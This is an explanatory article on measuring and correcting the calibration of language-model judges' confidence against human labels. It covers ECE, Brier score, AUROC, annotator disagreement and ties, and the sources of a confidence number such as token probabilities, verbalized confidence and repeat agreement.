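# Calibrating the confidence of language-model judges against human labels

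## What it means for a judge's confidence to be calibrated

A language-model judge is a large language model that grades text in place of a person. Developers use judges to compare chatbots, score summaries, decide whether a search result answers a query, and filter training data. With each verdict, a judge can also output a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that should equal the chance that the verdict is right. A judge's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often people agree with its verdicts, so that they agree with 80% of the verdicts at confidence 0.8, 60% of those at 0.6, and so on.

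Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, established the usual way of using language models as judges. They wanted a substitute for human ratings, which are slow and costly to collect, and found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They used judges in two main ways. In single-answer grading, the judge reads one answer and scores it. In pairwise comparison, it reads a question with two answers, A and B, and picks the better one or declares a tie. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) includes typical prompts for both, one for a whole-number score from 0 to 100 and the other for A, B or TIE plus a confidence rating.

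A human label is a person's verdict on the same item the judge evaluates. People disagree, so the label is often a majority vote. Some studies instead use an answer key, which gives the objectively correct answer.

A judge that agrees with human labels 80% of the time still gets one verdict in five wrong, and the main reason to want a confidence with each verdict is to help identify which ones. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the obvious workflow of accepting confident verdicts automatically and sending the rest to people. Someone who can tolerate 10% disagreement, and so accepts every verdict with confidence above 0.9, is relying on 0.9 to mean a 90% chance of agreeing with people. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested this approach with GPT-4-turbo as a judge of summaries. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the accepted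 verdicts reached 90% human agreement in only 42% of the runs.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, add that a miscalibrated judge biases rankings and win rates. This is true when the calculation uses the judge's confidence, for instance by averaging its probabilities. If a win rate is calculated only by counting verdicts, wrong verdicts can distort it, but the judge's confidence in them has no effect.

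### The definition, for one answer and for two

The formal condition, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, stated for image and text classifiers, carries over to judges directly:

P(label agrees | confidence = p) = p, for every p

The vertical bar means "given". Of all the verdicts with confidence p, the share that the labels support should be p. A single verdict can't satisfy or violate this condition, because a verdict at 0.7 is either right or wrong. Whether a judge is calibrated also depends on the items it is judging. For judges scored against answer keys, Afrin and Shihab (2026) point out in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that after a change of task, a judge may still rank answers in the right order even though its probabilities have become unusable.

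For single answers, the definition of calibration applies once there is an event that can happen or fail to happen, such as "a person would also pass this answer". A quality score alone is not a confidence, because it doesn't give the probability of such an event. For example, a score of 80 out of 100 for an essay does not mean that something is 80% likely.

Pairwise verdicts come with the event built in, but there are two ways to write the probability. Let q be the judge's probability that A is better. The verdict is A when q is above 0.5 and B when it is below, and the confidence in the verdict is the larger of q and 1 − q. So q = 0.2 means "B, with confidence 0.8", and a confidence obtained in this way never falls below 0.5. (If the judge may also declare a tie, there are three probabilities to add up, and the confidence is the one belonging to the verdict given.)

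If q is calibrated, the confidence in the verdict is calibrated too. If people prefer A in 20% of the pairs with q = 0.2, they prefer B in the other 80%, which matches the judge's confidence of 0.8 in B. But the confidence can be calibrated when q is not. For example, a judge might give 100 verdicts at confidence 0.9, half for A and half for B, and people might agree with 40 of the 50 A verdicts and all 50 B verdicts. The confidence is calibrated because people agree with 90 of the 100 verdicts, but 0.9 is too high for the A verdicts, which are right 80% of the time, and too low for the B verdicts, which are always right.

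Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, give a more extreme version, in which two predicted labels both carry confidence 0.6 but are right 20% and 100% of the time. The average accuracy is 60%, which matches the confidence, but the confidence is off by 0.4 for each label. They recommend checking calibration separately for each predicted label. The competing definitions of calibration can differ even when there are only two classes, as the A and B example shows, although Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) write in the survey *Classifier Calibration* that they coincide in that case.

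Calibration is worth checking separately for verdicts that pick the first answer and verdicts that pick the second, because many judges favour whichever answer comes first. Such a judge's confidence will tend to be too high when it picks the first answer and too low when it picks the second. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders with no tie allowed, and swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of the verdicts, depending on the judge. *SCOPE* (2026) therefore combines the probability for answer A from both orders before computing a confidence.

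### The reliability diagram and expected calibration error

One can check calibration by sorting the verdicts into bins of similar confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with its agreement rate. A reliability diagram plots agreement rate against average confidence. The points fall on the diagonal if the judge is calibrated and below it if the judge is overconfident. The idea comes from weather forecasting. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a 1920 table of 123 rain forecasts, in which rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%.

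Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number. With N verdicts in all, and nₖ verdicts in bin k with average confidence cₖ and agreement rate aₖ,

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |aₖ − cₖ|

Suppose a judge gives 150 verdicts. It attaches 0.9 to 100 of them, and people agree with 70. It attaches 0.6 to the other 50, and people agree with 28, or 56%. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.04, and

ECE = (100/150) · 0.20 + (50/150) · 0.04 ≈ 0.147

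On average, then, the stated confidence differs from the agreement rate by about 15 percentage points. The judge is overconfident in both bins, but the formula takes absolute values, so the result would be the same if the judge were underconfident by the same amount in one of them.

ECE can hide miscalibration when its bins are too wide. If people in the example had agreed with all 50 of the verdicts at 0.6, the ECE with two bins would be 0.267, which is very poor. With all 150 verdicts in one bin, the average confidence and the agreement rate (120/150) would both be 0.8, so the ECE would be zero. The underconfidence at 0.6 would cancel the overconfidence in the other verdicts. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that, leaving sampling noise aside, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it, and gives a case where the true error is 0.5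 but two bins show almost none of it. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) found the same problem in a real image classifier, whose measured calibration error was about 0.02 with the customary 15 bins and at least twice that with finer ones.

Finer bins have the opposite problem, because each holds few verdicts and chance alone produces gaps. A perfectly calibrated judge with 50 verdicts at 0.6 will show a gap of about 0.055 on average, so the 0.04 gap in the original example is not evidence of miscalibration. The 0.20 gap at 0.9 is more than six standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance. Reliability diagrams are also unstable in small samples. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted three months of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, and got drastically different diagrams from 9, 10 and 11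 bins. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no estimator of the squared version of this error can guarantee accuracy at a given sample size without extra assumptions.

### Brier score and log loss

For these reasons careful studies report ECE beside a score that needs no bins. The two common ones compare each confidence pᵢ with the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the label agrees with the verdict and 0 if it does not:

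Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Log loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Lower is better for both. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that stating the true probability gives the best expected score. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If people agree with a group of verdicts at rate r and the judge states p, the expected score is

r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p² = (p − r)² + r(1 − r)

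The second term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only at p = r, so stating r minimizes the expected penalty. With r = 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.25 for stating 0.9 and 0.21 for stating 0.7. If the penalty were the absolute error |p − y| instead, a judge that is right 70% of the time would do best to state 1.0 every time.

Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. The penalty for a wrong verdict is 2.3 at a confidence of 0.9 and infinite at 1.0. This is a practical problem with judges that write "100%", so Afrin and Shihab keep every stated probability at least one millionth away from 0 and 1, which caps the penalty at about 13.8.

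In the 150-verdict example, the judge's confidences have a Brier score of 0.249 and a log loss of 0.739. A constant confidence of 0.5, which gives no information, would score 0.250 and 0.693. So although 65% of the judge's verdicts are right, its confidences are barely better than a constant 0.5 on Brier score and worse on log loss.

### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that the labels support, 98 out of 150 in the example. It does not determine whether a judge is calibrated. A judge that is right 55% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.55 is calibrated despite its low accuracy.

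Discrimination is how well the confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, regardless of its numerical level. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means perfect separation.

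The Brier score contains both properties, and one can pull them apart. Write ȳ for overall accuracy and keep aₖ and cₖ as before. As *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives, when every verdict in a bin has the same confidence,

Brier = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/N)(aₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The first term is miscalibration. The second is discrimination, which lowers the score and grows as the bins' agreement rates spread out around the average. The third is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew only the judge's accuracy. For the 150 verdicts, the terms are 0.0272, 0.0044 and 0.2265, so miscalibration raises the score about six times as much as discrimination lowers it.

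The table shows the same 150 verdicts with four different sets of confidences. The middle two rows use agreement rates calculated from the same labels used to score them, so their results look slightly too good.

| Confidence attached to the verdicts | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as stated | 0.147 | 0.249 | 0.739 | 0.57 |
| 0.70 and 0.56, the true agreement rates | 0 | 0.222 | 0.636 | 0.57 |
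| 0.653 for every verdict | 0 | 0.226 | 0.645 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 for every verdict | 0.153 | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.50 |

The judge in the third row always states its own average accuracy, so its ECE is zero, but its confidence is useless for choosing which verdicts to send to a person. ECE alone does not distinguish it from the judge in the second row. The Brier score and log loss do, though the difference is small with a judge that discriminates this weakly.

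In practice, confidence scores with similar calibration error can differ in how well they separate right verdicts from wrong ones. Jung and colleagues found this with GPT-4-turbo judging chatbot answers. The probability of the verdict token and the confidence that the judge wrote out had nearly identical ECE, but their AUROCs were 0.64 and 0.55. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open models choose the more relevant of two passages, and one model's confidence averaged 0.979 when it was right and 0.963 when it was wrong. Differences in the third decimal place may still help rank the verdicts, but these averages are too close for anyone to set a sensible threshold by eye.

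Some papers use the word "calibration" for discrimination, or how well scores separate the classes. *PRECISE* (2026) describes Claude 3 Sonnet's calibration as excellent because relevant items mostly scored above 0.5 and irrelevant ones mostly below 0.4. These scores separate the classes well, but a histogram of scores for each class does not show whether 80% of the items scored 0.8 were relevant, as calibration requires.

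Aiming for a low calibration error can also make predictions worse. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, re-examined a correction for image classifiers that Gupta and Ramdas had recommended because of its low calibration error. On a data set with 100 classes, the correction cut the miscalibration term by more than 90%, but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3% and the Brier score more than doubled.

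Comparing Brier scores across tasks can mislead, because the uncertainty term depends on the task. On the four-choice questions of *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a model that guesses at random and states 0.25 scores 0.1875. Lower is better, so it scores well ahead of the judge in the example, which has a score of 0.249 but is right far more often. Brier scores are safe to compare between judges that made the same two-way choices on the same items, and should otherwise appear beside accuracy.

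Finally, correcting the confidence does not make it better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. Afrin and Shihab prove that any strictly increasing map from old confidences to new ones leaves the AUROC unchanged, as in the first two rows of the table. Platt scaling, a common correction that fits a logistic curve to labelled examples, is normally a map of this kind. It can lower an overconfident 0.9 to an accurate 0.7, but right and wrong verdicts that were mixed together at 0.9 will be just as mixed at 0.7.

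## What the human labels stand for

A calibrated confidence is the probability that the label agrees with the verdict, so its value depends on where the label comes from. Suppose a judge prefers answer A to answer B, and so do 70% of people. If the label is the verdict of one random person, it agrees with the judge with probability 0.70. If it is the majority verdict of three random people, it agrees whenever at least two of them pick A:

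0.7³ + 3 · 0.7² · 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The same calculation for a majority of five gives 0.837, and A would certainly win if everyone voted. Each number is the correct confidence for its own kind of label, even though the judge and the two answers are the same in every case.

With real labels, too, a judge can look better just because the human reference combines more labels per item. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) kept the texts and the models' outputs fixed and changed only the human reference. The models generally agreed more closely with the majority of three human coders than with individual coders.

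With an expert panel, the arithmetic is the same, but the 70% has to be a share of experts, which may differ greatly from the share of ordinary users. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts labelled each of 100 samples, and GPT-5-Thinking matched their majority preference 75.3% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how often a single expert or a member of the public would agree with the model. If a panel gives scores instead of votes, someone also has to choose a pass mark to define the event that the confidence refers to, and moving the mark changes the probability.

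One can also make the share itself the target instead of a verdict, so that the ideal output for the example is 0.70. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) does this, with the caveat that a share estimated from a few people may differ from the share in the population. With five annotators, the closest possible shares to 70% are 60% and 80%, and the standard error is about 20 percentage points.

### Why a correction for one label is wrong for another

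Recalibration means fitting a function on a labelled sample that turns a judge's raw confidence into a calibrated probability. If each label in the sample is the majority vote of five annotators, the function should give the example item 0.837. A developer who reads this as the chance that the next user will agree overestimates that chance by almost 14 percentage points.

The formula above converts one curve into the other only if every item at a given confidence is equally contested. Suppose everyone prefers the judge's choice on half of the items, and only 40% of people do on the other half. A random person agrees with 70% of the verdicts. A majority of three agrees with all of the first half and 35.2% of the second, or 67.6% overall, which is less than for a single person. Converting correctly requires several labels per item on at least part of the sample.

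Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, showed how much the two targets can differ. They used ChaosNLI, a data set in which 100 people label each pair of sentences according to whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They built an "oracle" that outputs the exact vote shares for each item. Its top label always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average confidence is only 75%, which gives it an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, an ordinary text classifier with 74% accuracy, had a better ECE of 0.14. Temperature scaling, which uses a single parameter to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme, cut RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03, but the average distance between its probabilities and the vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

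Baan and colleagues conclude that the majority vote is a bad calibration target when people disagree. It is the right target for some uses, however. Someone who needs to predict the decisions of a five-person panel should calibrate to five-person panels. But it is a mistake to treat the resulting confidence as the chance that a person agrees. The gap between the two is unusually wide on ChaosNLI, because its creators picked items on which no label had won more than three of the five original votes.

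Disagreement is common in ordinary preference data too. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two data sets of paired chatbot answers, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with three to five annotators per pair. Preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Most of the disagreements involved things like length, format or an ambiguous request. Errors in the answers played a part in only 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models, which score answers for use in training chatbots. On MultiPref pairs where the annotators agreed, a model trained on majority labels gave its preferred answer an average probability of 0.79, against 0.67 for one trained on every annotator's label. The direction of this difference is consistent with the 70% example, though the difference on HelpSteer2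 was much smaller (0.75 against 0.72).

Judges don't seem to detect when annotators disagree. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested declared a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators were divided and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. Asking a judge to predict the vote shares may not help much. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) had a GPT-5.6 model do this for 3,113 ChaosNLI items. Its prediction error was three times the difference between two random halves of the annotators, while its stated confidence averaged above 90 out of 100.

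### When several ratings are defensible

A single person can also be torn between two ratings. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studied tasks whose instructions allow more than one reasonable rating. For example, a comment might be toxic on one reading and harmless on another. Most rating tasks make people choose one rating, so the label doesn't record that they were unsure.

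Suppose 40% of raters call a comment toxic. Those 40% could be sure it is toxic and the other 60% sure it isn't. Or 20% could be sure it is, 40% sure it isn't, and the remaining 40% could find both ratings reasonable and split evenly when they have to choose. The recorded answers are identical, but 60% of raters consider "toxic" defensible in the second case, compared with 40% in the first. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone can't distinguish such cases, however many are collected, unless raters have an option such as "maybe" and clear instructions to use it when both ratings are reasonable.

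Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Each judge gave a single forced-choice rating and a "response set" of all the ratings it found reasonable. The researchers then selected the best judge by various measures of agreement with people, and checked how well it did at two practical jobs, filtering content and estimating how common a property is. Judges selected by forced-choice agreement did up to 31% worse than those selected by response sets.

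The choice of measure could nearly reverse a ranking. In an earlier version of the paper, which compared eight judges, Guerdan and colleagues found that Mistral Small was the best judge of toxicity by response sets and the second worst by forced choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best by forced choice, was 30% less consistent than Mistral Small with the human decisions about what to filter. When the task was rating the fluency of summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo came out best on a standard measure of the distance between forced-choice distributions. Using that model instead of the best available judge would have added 28 percentage points of error to the estimated share of fluent summaries.

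A weakness of these results is that nobody collected response sets from people. The existing data sets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often a rater who chose one rating would also have accepted the other. They varied this probability over the range they had measured in the judges, which for fluency ran from 0.10 to 0.53 depending on the judge. The toxicity ranking therefore assumes that people would accept both ratings about as often as language models do. The fluency result assumes that people would accept only the rating they chose, but the ranking still changed because the judges sometimes accepted both.

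Calibrating a judge on forced-choice labels only supports probabilities about what raters choose when they must pick one answer. In the second toxicity case above, a filter meant to catch anything a reasonable person could call toxic needs the 60%, but recalibration on forced choices would give it 40%. Guerdan and colleagues found that about 100 items rated both ways were enough to recover most of the benefit of response sets when selecting a judge.

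### Ties, annotator error and shared bias

Ties raise the same problem in a simpler form. Suppose the judge picks A with the same confidence in 100 pairs, and the human labels are 60 for A, 25 for B and 15 ties. The agreement rate is 60% if a tie counts as disagreement, 67.5% if it counts as half, and 70.6% if ties are dropped. Each convention gives a different curve, and if ties are dropped, the curve doesn't reflect how often people see no difference. This matters because judges often pick a winner where people see a tie. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the judge did so in 42.6% of the MultiPref pairs that most annotators had called a tie, and in 51.9% of those in HelpSteer2.

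Where there is a right answer, annotators can simply get it wrong. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give a formula for the effect. Let θ be the true share of correct answers at some level of confidence, s the chance that an annotator passes a correct answer, and α the chance that the annotator passes an incorrect one. The share that annotators pass is

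r = sθ + α(1 − θ)

If annotators pass 90% of correct answers (s = 0.9) and 10% of incorrect ones (α = 0.1), a true rate of 95% appears as 86% in the labels, and a true rate of 20% appears as 26%. The fitted curve is therefore too flat, and a judge calibrated to the truth will look overconfident. If annotators are lenient and pass 30% of incorrect answers, the true rate of 20% appears as 42%, so the curve also moves up.

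Reversing the formula gives θ = (r − α)/(s − α), but using it requires knowing the two error rates. Estimating them takes a set of answers whose correctness has been settled, for instance by expert review. The rates must also be the same at every level of confidence, which is doubtful if the items that are hard for the judge are also hard for people. For the lenient annotators, the correction divides by 0.6, which makes the error bars about two thirds wider even when the error rates are known exactly.

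Majority voting removes most independent errors by annotators but makes a shared bias worse. If each annotator is right 80% of the time, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. If each annotator has a 70% chance of choosing a longer but worse answer, a majority of five will choose it 84% of the time.

Recalibration can't remove a bias that the judge shares with the annotators. Suppose the judge picks the longer answer in 100 pairs, always with confidence 0.9. Careful checking would support 60 of these verdicts, but the annotators also like long answers and agree with 85. Recalibration lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.85, which will also look calibrated on new labels from the same annotators. Collecting more of their labels would give a more precise estimate of how often they agree with the judge, but it wouldn't bring the confidence closer to 0.6.

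A 70/30 split in the labels might reflect a real difference in taste, in which case the right confidence is 0.70. It could also come from a 30% error rate on a pair where one answer is plainly better, in which case the right confidence in that answer is 1. Lail notes that one label from each annotator can't separate the two. Asking the same people to rate some items again would help distinguish them, since a person with a settled preference should mostly repeat it. It would not expose a shared bias, because people will repeat that just as consistently.

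### Answer keys and stand-in labels

Many papers on judge calibration use no human labels. Some use an answer key instead, which is free once a benchmark exists and can cover thousands of items. Another reason to prefer a key is human error. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue in *JudgeBench* that people working under time pressure are unreliable on hard questions and may favour an answer because it is longer or sounds more plausible. Their benchmark contains 350 pairs of answers to questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, with one correct and one incorrect answer in each pair. Tian and colleagues used it to measure the overconfidence of 14 models.

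Results like these show whether a judge's confidence tracks correctness, but not how often people would agree with it, particularly on questions of style, which JudgeBench deliberately excludes. The results also depend on the scoring rule. Tan and colleagues present each pair in both orders and count inconsistent verdicts as wrong, so a judge that flips a coin each time scores 25%. Tian and colleagues report an accuracy of 20% for one model, Mistral-Nemo, which would be very strange if each two-way choice were scored separately and suggests that they used a similar rule. If so, part of the overconfidence comes from comparing a judge's confidence in one verdict with its chance of getting two right.

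Other experiments use the answer key to simulate human labels. Choi and colleagues took 8,000 multiple-choice questions and used the correct answers for a sample of them as the labels. This is a fair way to test a sampling method, because researchers can compare the estimate with the truth. But the simulated annotators never make mistakes or disagree, so real ones would usually give less precise results for the same number of labels.

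A stand-in label is a verdict from another model, usually a stronger one, used in place of a person's. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025), for example, takes its preference data from simulated human feedback, despite its title. Stand-in labels make large experiments affordable, including one on Chatbot Arena data discussed later, and researchers can use them to test whether a correction recovers a known target. Agreement rates with stand-in labels are harder to interpret. If both models rate long answers higher than people do, for example, the judge will look more accurate than it would against human labels. The only way to find out is to have people label some of the same items.

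## How a confidence number is obtained from a judge

Recalibration pairs each human label with a raw confidence from the judge. The usual sources are the probability of the judge's verdict token, a number the judge writes when asked how sure it is, and the share of repeated runs that give the same verdict. Each measures how strongly the judge favours its verdict, which may not match how often people agree with that verdict.

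### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each one it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. To get a confidence this way, a developer shows the judge a question and two answers, asks for a reply of just A or B, and reads the logits of those two tokens at the point where the verdict goes. Tian and colleagues apply the softmax to the two logits l_A and l_B:

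p(A) = exp(l_A) / (exp(l_A) + exp(l_B)), p(B) = exp(l_B) / (exp(l_A) + exp(l_B))

The confidence is the larger of p(A) and p(B), which depend only on the difference between the logits l_A and l_B. If l_A is 1.4 higher than l_B, then p(A) = 1/(1 + e^−1.4) ≈ 0.80, so the verdict is A with confidence 0.80. Commercial interfaces usually return log probabilities instead of logits, but the formula gives the same result with either.

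When the judge scores a single answer from 1 to 5, the same method gives a probability for each score, and one can use these as weights in an average:

mean score = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + 3·p(3) + 4·p(4) + 5·p(5)

Suppose a judge assigns scores 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.02, 0.08, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.15 for one answer and 0.01, 0.04, 0.15, 0.45 and 0.35 for another. The most likely score is 4 in both cases, so a judge that writes only its top score would rate the answers equally. Their mean scores differ, at 3.63 and 4.09.

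*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared using the mean score with using the most likely score on two benchmarks of paired answers, RewardBench and MT-Bench. Using the mean identified the preferred answer more often in 92 of 120 combinations of model, prompt and data. Much of the gain came from ties. When GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 9, its most likely scores tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and the preferred answer had the higher mean in 72% of those.

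The same probabilities used to compute a mean score can also give a confidence, which the mean itself does not. If a pass means a score of 4 or 5, the judge's probability of a pass is 0.60 for the first answer and 0.80 for the second. For a pairwise confidence, one can calculate the chance that a score drawn for the second answer is higher than one drawn for the first, counting ties as half, which gives 0.645 in the example.

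The formula for p(A) ignores every token other than A and B. If the probability is 0.06 for A, 0.02 for B and 0.92 for words like "Both" or "The", the formula gives 0.75, although the judge was probably not about to give a verdict. It is therefore worth recording the total probability on the verdict tokens and rejecting the reading when the total is low. A letter with a leading space is often a separate token from the letter alone, and then both should count. Wang and colleagues look for the verdict where the requested format puts it. If the format gives no position, they use the last position where verdict tokens hold more than half of the probability. With open models, they also write the start of the reply themselves, for example "Rating A:", so that a score should come next.

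Some probability can also be missing because an interface returns only the most likely tokens. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o score answers from 1 to 99 without reasoning, OpenAI's interface returned only the top 20 tokens, and the scores among them held 88% to 90% of the probability on average.

The text before the verdict also affects the confidence number. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open models had given to factual questions and measured the probability of each answer after different prompts. The average probability was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of the answers changed too, and AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76. The effect may be smaller for a one-letter verdict, since the answers in this study could be several tokens long. Even so, fitting a correction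 with one judging prompt and using it with another would be risky.

### Why reasoning pushes the probability towards 1

Many judges write out their reasoning before the verdict. The reasoning usually reaches a conclusion before the verdict token, which just repeats it. The token's probability is therefore close to 1, even if the judge could easily have reasoned to the opposite verdict.

The judge's overall probability of choosing A is an average over all the reasoning texts r that it might have written:

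p(A) = Σᵣ p(r) · p(A | r)

Suppose the reasoning favours A in 60% of runs and B in 40%, and the judge then writes the matching letter with probability 0.99. Across runs, p(A) = 0.6 · 0.99 + 0.4 · 0.01 ≈ 0.60. But in any one run, the verdict token that matches the reasoning has probability 0.99, because that probability is conditioned on only one of the possible reasoning texts.

Wang and colleagues measured this effect by asking judges for a verdict with and without a short explanation first. They calculated the standard deviation of the verdict probabilities, which is 0 if all the probability is on one option and 0.5 if it is split evenly between two. For GPT-4o choosing between RewardBench answers, the average was 0.002 with an explanation and 0.065 without one. On MT-Bench, it was 0.012 with an explanation and 0.114 without. Even 0.065 is small, since a pair with that standard deviation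 has a probability of 0.996 on the favoured answer. Leaving out the explanation spreads the probabilities somewhat, but the judge is still nearly certain most of the time.

Asking a judge for a verdict without an explanation can make the verdict less accurate. GPT-4o's accuracy at choosing the better answer rose from 88.6% to 90.5% on RewardBench without an explanation, but fell from 87.3% to 85.9% on MT-Bench. The accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B, a small model trained as a judge, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench. Wang and colleagues tried only one reasoning prompt for each kind of task, and their models wrote brief explanations, not the long reasoning of more recent models.

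*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested seven judges that reason before answering. When confidence was based on maximum token probability, its AUROC on JudgeBench ranged from 0.44 to 0.64. For five of the seven judges it was below 0.52, which is at best little better than chance.

### When the interface hides the probabilities

Developers often can't get token probabilities. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a guide to calling Claude through OpenAI's software, lists the field for them as always empty. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user writes that the probabilities have been missing from OpenAI's reasoning models since o1-preview. The field is also empty in a sample GPT-5 reply in Microsoft's documentation.

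Some later models return the probabilities when reasoning is off, but not reliably. A user in another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, got them from GPT-5.4 but not from GPT-5.4-mini. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a third user reports that the probabilities were missing when the reply had to follow a fixed JSON format, which many judging programs require. These are individual reports and the behaviour may have changed since, so it is best to test the exact model and settings. An unsupported request may not produce an error message. Anthropic, for example, warns that its compatible interface silently ignores most unsupported fields.

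### Verbalized confidence

Verbalized confidence works with any interface, because the judge writes it as ordinary text. Tian and colleagues ask for the verdict and the confidence in one reply. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, to 0 so that the result is reproducible.

The exact question determines what the number means. If the developer asks the judge for the probability that answer A is better, one number gives both the verdict and the confidence. The developer can easily check its consistency by swapping the two answers, because the new probability and the old one should add up to 1.

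If a judge first picks one of two options and then reports its confidence in that choice, the number should be at least 0.5. A reply of 0.3 is ambiguous. It could mean that the judge now rates the other option higher, or it could be on a scale where 0 means a pure guess. The prompt should therefore define the number as the probability that the verdict is right, and state whose label determines what is right, for example one person's or a majority's.

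A confidence rating from 1 to 5 is not a probability, so checking whether a 4 is too high requires measuring how often people agree with verdicts rated 4. Recalibration can still use the rating as input, but the rating distinguishes at most five levels of confidence.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* collected a 1 to 5 confidence rating, a stated probability that response A is better, and token probabilities for 490 pairs of responses. The judge only had to output a letter for the token probabilities, and most of those for A were above 0.8 or below 0.2. The stated probabilities were more spread out and closer to how often A actually won.

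Numbers that models write tend to bunch at round values. In the same paper, GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different scores, roughly as many as there are multiples of 5 on the scale. As a result, it gave both answers the same score in 67% of the pairs it was meant to tell apart. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-4o's token probabilities on a 99-point scale. Multiples of 5 had an average probability of 0.036, compared with 0.002 for the numbers next to them.

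Stated confidence also tends to be high, as it was in Lail's experiment. If a judge writes "95" for most of its verdicts, recalibration can't separate those verdicts. Where token probabilities are available, averaging the numbers the judge might have written, weighted by their probabilities, can separate some of them. Prompt wording may also help. Radharapu and colleagues got better-calibrated numbers when they told judges to discuss their uncertainty in hedged language before stating a confidence.

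### How models produce a stated confidence

Two 2026 papers looked inside models to find where their stated confidence comes from. Both studied models that were answering questions rather than judging other models' answers, so the findings may not carry over to judges.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, whether a model works out its confidence only when it has to write it down. They swapped the internal activations at the token just after the answer between questions with high and low stated confidence. The stated confidence moved towards that of the question the activations came from, although the question and answer in the prompt hadn't changed. This suggests that the model forms an estimate as soon as it finishes the answer and retrieves it later. The activations also predicted stated confidence better than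 token probabilities alone did, so the written number seems to be more than a copy of the token probability.

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied two models with about 3 billion parameters each. They found a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, that pushed the models towards high confidence numbers after wrong answers. Adjusting these components cut the ECE of Llama-3.2-3B on one set of questions from 0.570 to 0.020. A weaker adjustment gave a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146 against 0.161), so the stronger adjustment had evidently made the confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

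### Repeat agreement

A developer measures repeat agreement by sending the same prompt several times and counting the verdicts. Tian and colleagues use ten runs at a temperature of 0.7. If eight runs return A and two return B, the verdict is A with confidence 0.8.

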